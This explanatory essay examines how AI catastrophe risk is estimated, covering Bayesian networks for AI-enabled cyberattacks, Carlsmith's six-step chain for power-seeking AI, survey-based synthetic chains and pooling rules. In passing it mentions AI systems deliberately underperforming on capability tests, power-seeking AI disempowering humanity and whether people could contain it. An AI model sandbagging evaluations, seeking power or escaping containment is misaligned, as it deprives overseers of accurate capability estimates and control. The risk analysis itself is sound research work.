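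When the shared cause is known, a better solution is to add it to the model as an input. Murray and colleagues note that tests may understate what an AI can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the AI deliberately underperformed. This would lower the estimates in all nine models at once, and they expect it to matter more than any other input once models include it. Ranking the four existing factors cannot reveal this, because the shared cause is not one of them.

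A Bayesian network can represent such shared causes. It is a diagram in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables with arrows leading into it. Suppose AI capability is equally likely to be high or low, and each step of an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 if it is high and 0.2 if it is low. Each step then succeeds half the time on average. Multiplying these averages for ten steps gives a probability of about 0.001 that all of them succeed, but the correct probability is 0.054, about 55 times as high.

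SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they have no variable for this kind of shared uncertainty. Experts instead estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps succeeded. In this example the correct estimates would be 0.5, 0.68, 0.76 and so on, because each success is evidence of high capability. The product of the estimates is exact if the experts make this adjustment, but they can easily forget to.

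Some of the researchers who wrote about the workshop had earlier proposed a network for judging whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold. It represents the whole system of capabilities, attackers and defences rather than one attack in detail. The analyst can set a variable, such as the strength of a defence, to different values and see how much the probability of crossing the threshold changes. If the arrows represent causes correctly, this avoids attributing an effect to an input that is only correlated with the real cause.

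These networks can require many judgements. A variable that depends on five yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of their 32 combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Few experts could supply so many probabilities consistently. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### Attackers and defenders who respond

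Unlike the parts of a structure, attackers change their methods when defences improve. SaferAI leaves new defences out of its models because it expects that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If a model multiplies its inputs and the others stay fixed, halving the success probability of any necessary step halves the damage. But if attackers responded by making 50% more attempts, the damage would fall by only a quarter. A derivative or importance measure calculated with everything else held fixed would then overstate the benefit of the defence.

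Attackers can also drop a step. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal data and encrypt files, but increasingly it only steals data. For those attacks, even a careful expert estimate of how often encryption succeeds is irrelevant.

To account for such responses, analysts can compare scenarios that each pair a defence with a plausible response to it, and rank the defences by the damage that remains. Jackson and colleagues also discuss simulations of interacting attackers and defenders, but these need even more inputs that nobody has measured. Simple models that analysts update often may be more useful. The workshop's participants generally wanted analysts to update models after events such as the release of a much more capable AI, in addition to any fixed schedule.

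### Several models instead of one

A sensitivity index ranks only the inputs that are in the model. Analysts disagree about whether to model AI misuse with fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks. If attackers use a route that the model omits, every index may be accurate for the model but misleading about the actual risk.

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will need several models, partly because different decisions need different models. A model for finding the best defence must represent the causes of an attack well, while one for enforcing a limit must show clearly whether the limit has been crossed. Differences between models' results also show which structural assumptions matter. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank one defence above another, which may be all a defender needs to know.

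Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share experts, benchmarks or data, because they may then share errors. Weather forecasters combine models using Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models with a better record of prediction. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so any weights would be another judgement. Until a record exists, it seems better to report each model's result and ranking separately than to average them.

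These choices also matter for regulation. Signatories to the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act that provide the most advanced general-purpose models commit to modelling and estimating systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code does not define those methods, and researchers have not agreed on them either.

Jackson and colleagues recommend cautious, upper-end estimates for comparing a risk with a regulatory limit. Models built from selected scenarios tend to give low estimates, because they leave out attacks that nobody chose to model. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions directly on their figures without further validation, but think the figures can help to set priorities. A ranking used for that purpose should at least remain stable when the analyst changes the experts, the correlations and the attackers' response.

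## Estimates of AI catastrophe built from chains of judgements

SaferAI's modellers could at least start from incident reports. Nobody has such records for an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Analysts who want a probability for it often split the path into steps, judge each step and multiply. The best-known example comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. These are its six steps, all by 2070:

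| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build and afford AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
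| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. As with SaferAI's attack steps, multiplying is correct if each answer takes the earlier steps into account. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Derivatives are of little use for ranking these steps, because a 1% rise in the probability of any of them raises the product by 1%. The steps differ in how far their probabilities could rise. Making step 3 or step 5 certain would raise the product to 12.8%, while making step 6 certain would raise it only to 5.4%. Making step 1 certain would raise it to 7.9%, but anyone who learned that such systems had arrived early should probably revise step 3 as well. Carlsmith remarks under step 3 that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for,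 and an early arrival would leave less time.

Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% with low probabilities for the steps to about 40% with high ones. Sampling the probabilities from distributions gave a narrower range but missed some of the correlations between them.

Carlsmith also warns of three problems with long chains. First, people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as less related than they are. Second, they may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, so that adding steps lowers the result. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% cannot get more than 53% from six steps, or 35% from ten. Third, a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, which makes the product a lower bound. A three-step version gave 4.6%, but that is weak evidence against the second problem, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent.

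### Synthetic chains from a survey

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI risk. Its central estimate was a 15% probability of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented. A health economist entered an essay arguing that most such estimates were far too high because they ignored uncertainty about the individual steps.

The essay used a survey of 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. They gave probabilities for steps 2 to 6 of Carlsmith's chain and for one new step, that nobody deliberately uses the AI to wipe out humanity. Pooling the answers to each question and multiplying the six results gave 18.7%. The economist then did the following:

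1. Pick one answer to each question at random, usually from six different people.
2. Multiply the six answers to get a synthetic chain.
3. Repeat until there are 5,000 chains.

About half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. The headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the chains' odds. The calculation converts each probability p to odds p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. The economist concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and advised funders to plan separately for a low-risk and a high-risk world.

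The pattern did not depend on one set of answers. Between 35% and 40% of chains still gave a risk below 3% when the economist used only the experts' answers, or the published answers of Carlsmith and ten reviewers, adjusted to fit the prize question. Merging the six steps into four produced fewer chains with a very low risk but hardly changed the geometric mean. However, all these checks combine the answers in the same way, and that method is the problem.

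### The same method applied to the Fermi paradox

The essay took its method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem bound to exist, yet we see no sign of any. Estimates of N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, usually multiply seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation lasts.

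Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which the probability of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the probability is 1 in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%.

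They then made synthetic estimates of N by drawing each factor from the values in the literature. The average was 53 million and the median was 100, but N was below 1 in 30% of the draws, so an empty galaxy should not surprise us much.

Here the uncertainty does change the answer, because the question is whether any civilisations exist. For a given N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about exp(−N), which is close to 1 when N is far below 1 and practically 0 when N is 100 or 100 million. Wider uncertainty raises the overall chance of an empty galaxy by putting more of the distribution below 1, and the enormous values at the other end cannot offset that increase.

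In the AI chain, the product is already the probability of the event in question, so the overall probability is the mean of the product, as it was for the nuclear plant, and high values count in full. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain, draws the same distinction and calls the apparent fall in AI risk an illusion. When users of the interactive version widen the uncertainty on all six steps, the median of the product falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes.

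### Why the estimate fell

For any two uncertain quantities,

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + cov(X, Y),

where the covariance is zero if X and Y are independent. The average of a product of independent steps is therefore the product of their averages, however uncertain each step is. In reply to questions about the essay, the economist worked out several other summaries of the survey, which make it possible to see where the fall came from:

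| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Plain average for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Plain average of the synthetic chains | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the synthetic chains | 1.6% |

The second and third results should be equal apart from sampling error, and they nearly are. A few missing answers may also contribute to the difference. So replacing single numbers with distributions did not lower the average.

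The estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% because the geometric mean of odds is applied at different stages. When it is applied to the answers for a single step, those close to certainty raise the result. Answers of 50%, 90% and 99.9%, for instance, give 95%, while their plain average is 80%. When it is applied to the finished chains, products close to zero lower the result. This is why 18.7% is well above the plain average and 1.6% is well below it.

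### Steps that move together

The equation also shows what the synthetic chains leave out. If the steps tend to be high together or low together, the covariance is positive and the average product is higher. Suppose a chain has six steps, and the probability of each is either 0.2 or 0.9, with equal chances. The steps could vary independently, or one unknown fact could set all six to the same value:

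| Summary of the chains | Independent steps | Steps that all move together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.8% | 26.6% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Share of chains below 3% | 89% | 50% |

The average risk differs by a factor of almost ten between the two cases, but the geometric mean is identical, because the average logarithm of a product does not depend on how its factors are related. The geometric mean of odds, which the essay used, differs only slightly, at 0.60% and 0.84%. Even a one-in-four chance that a single fact sets all six steps, with the steps otherwise independent, raises the average to 8.7%, three times the figure for full independence.

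Drawing each step from a different respondent removes any correlation between one person's answers. A critic of the essay illustrated this with two people, one of whom gives 10% for each of six steps and the other 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If each step is instead drawn at random from either person, the resulting chains average 2.6%.

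The economist called this the strongest argument against the method, but replied that the correlations in the survey were mostly confined to the question about alignment (whether developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend), and that merging a step or two had not changed the overall pattern. But the low answers were more clustered than this reply suggests. Ten people gave a total of 19 answers below 10%. Three of them gave three or more such answers, compared with an expected 0.3 people if the 19 answers had been scattered at random over the survey.

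A more direct check is to multiply each respondent's own six answers. Those products average about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the synthetic chains, so mixing answers from different respondents lowered the average risk by nearly half. The geometric mean also fell, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The economist concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, and considered that error tolerable when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude. It is less tolerable for someone concerned with expected harm, which depends on the average.

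The interactive model shows a similar gap. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers together gives a median of 9.15%. Fitting a separate distribution to the answers for each step and drawing from them independently gives, according to the article, an even chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%. The gap is probably due in large part to the independent draws.

Some of the correlation between answers may only reflect people who are pessimistic about everything, and scrambling their answers would then remove a bias. But several of Carlsmith's steps plausibly share a cause. If AI systems are very hard to control, it is more likely both that some of them seek power and that nobody can stop them. It therefore seems better to keep each person's chain intact and to use the synthetic version to test how much the correlation matters.

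### Pooling the forecasters

If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. Someone who believes that the chains describe the worlds we might be in therefore cannot accept the headline figure of 1.6% as fair betting odds.

The economist defended the geometric mean of odds on the grounds that it has a good record in combining forecasts. Supporters point to two large comparisons in which it did better than the plain average or the median. It suits a group of forecasters who have each weighed all the evidence on the same question. One prominent supporter recommends the plain average instead for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. A synthetic chain is not anyone's considered forecast, so the case for the geometric mean applies, if at all, to the products of each respondent's own answers.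 The geometric mean of odds for those products is 2.3%, while their plain average is 17.3%. The choice of pooling rule therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than seven, and estimating the individual steps more carefully would not remove that difference.

A few extreme answers have a large influence on the geometric mean. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The essay had also replaced answers of 0% with 1%, because a single zero would have made the result zero.

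The choice of pooling method matters a lot even when people estimate the overall risk directly instead of multiplying steps. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models with 1,321 AI researchers who answered one overall question. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Roughly one in twenty must have answered zero or a number that rounds to zero, so the geometric mean of odds would again depend on how the analyst treats those answers.

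The AI models agreed much more closely. Their mean estimate was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. As with SaferAI's simulated experts, this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since the models probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, from a typical 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16.

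### The step that separates low-risk chains from high-risk ones

To find which step matters most, the economist compared the answers in chains that gave a risk below 3% with those in chains that gave a risk above 35%. This resembles comparing an input's values among failures with its values overall. Answers about the incentives to build advanced AI were much the same in both groups, so that step hardly distinguishes them. Almost no high-risk chains included a probability below 20% that alignment is hard, but many low-risk chains did.

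Two other steps gave the clearest separation. One was whether someone would deliberately use AI to wipe out humanity, which is outside the scope of an estimate about loss of control. The other was whether people could contain a power-seeking AI before it disempowered everyone. The economist recommended containment as the best subject for further research, and it was also the main point on which the experts and the other respondents differed. The experts put the chance that people would fail to contain such an AI at about three in four, while the others gave roughly even odds.

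This ranking is a better guide to where the respondents disagree than to what drives the average risk. Containment was the only step whose answers still spanned an order of magnitude after the trimming described above, and a few very low answers can put a step first on the log scale while hardly affecting the mean. The ranking also came from synthetic chains, so it leaves out facts that would change the probabilities of several steps at once. For example, if alignment proved easy, people might also find it easier to contain the systems that did misbehave. The ranking would then understate alignment's influence.

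Critics raised another problem with reading the chains as possible worlds: respondents gave only single numbers, which cannot distinguish two kinds of doubt. A respondent who answers 50% may think the outcome depends on events nobody can foresee, or may think alignment is either almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, but not know which. Research could settle only the second kind of doubt.

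The economist replied with the example of a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If the true figure is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician did the wiring, the owner should find out who it was before buying expensive insurance. This is a good argument for studying the distribution and not only its mean. But it depends on there being a discoverable fact, like who did the wiring, that determines the risk, and the spread of answers in a survey does not show that such a fact exists.

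### Chains, layers and races

These calculations all assume that catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what might prevent it. The two approaches can agree when each probability is a single number, but uncertainty affects them differently. Suppose survival needs six things to go right, each with a probability of 0.2 or 0.9 as before. The mean risk is 97.2%, the same as if each probability were exactly 0.55, but the median risk is 99.4%. Uncertainty now seems to increase the risk, for the same reason that it seemed to reduce it before. Reporting the mean avoids both effects.

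The mean still depends on which framing is closer to the truth. A chain of steps to catastrophe tends to underestimate the risk because, as Carlsmith acknowledged, it omits other routes to catastrophe. A list of ways to survive overestimates the risk if it leaves some out. The economist's critics expected that a survey based on a list of things that must go right would have produced a far higher risk from the same respondents. The economist replied that the question of structure needed its own essay, and that supporters of the other view had not published a model with numbers.

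Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model with several layers of safety, in which humanity survives if any layer works. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour either outcome should arrive at a higher probability of doom than they might first expect, because of how the layers are related. A calculation shows how this can happen. If four independent layers each fail half the time, all four fail with probability 1/16, or about 6%. If the layers instead share one unknown failure probability q, as the identical pumps did earlier, and q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each layer still fails half the time on average. But the probability that all four fail is now the average of q⁴, which is 1/5.

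*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses richer structures than a single chain: fault trees, which can include alternative routes to the same outcome, and influence diagrams, which show where people could intervene. Its scenarios concern AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and it offers the diagrams as a foundation for later numerical work. Omitting alternative routes can make an estimate much too low. Two independent routes with a 5% probability each give a total of 9.75%, so a chain that follows only one of them misses nearly half of the total.

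Users of the interactive model can account for doubts about its structure by adding broader arguments, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe were wrong, and choosing how much weight to give them against Carlsmith's steps. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights. An analyst who thinks the broader arguments point to 1% would then average this with Carlsmith's 5.1% and get about 3%. This changes the estimate more than most plausible revisions of a single step would, and the choice of weight is itself a judgement that nobody can test.

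Carlsmith's chain also does not explicitly model the order of events. In a follow-up essay, the health economist turned it into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, a solution to the alignment problem, and an unrelated catastrophe. This lowered the estimated risk from uncontrolled AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that drop came from other catastrophes happening first, so the overall risk of catastrophe did not fall by the full amount. Assuming that AI is invented in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the estimated risk, because it left more time to solve alignment.

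The estimate fell because the survey's median date for a solution was 2060, a few years after the median date for a catastrophe. In a model that used only the medians, the solution would always arrive too late, although about a fifth of respondents expected it to come first. The economist did not claim to have found the right structure, and noted that the model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely. The essay was meant to show that one overlooked assumption could change the estimate by a third.

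The race has the same weakness as the synthetic chains, because the model draws each date at random from the survey answers. Suppose the expected dates are 2055 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent, the solution comes first 41% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, as might happen if faster progress in AI brought both dates forward, the solution comes first only 23% of the time. If the real dates are correlated like this, the reduction to 6.7% is probably too large.
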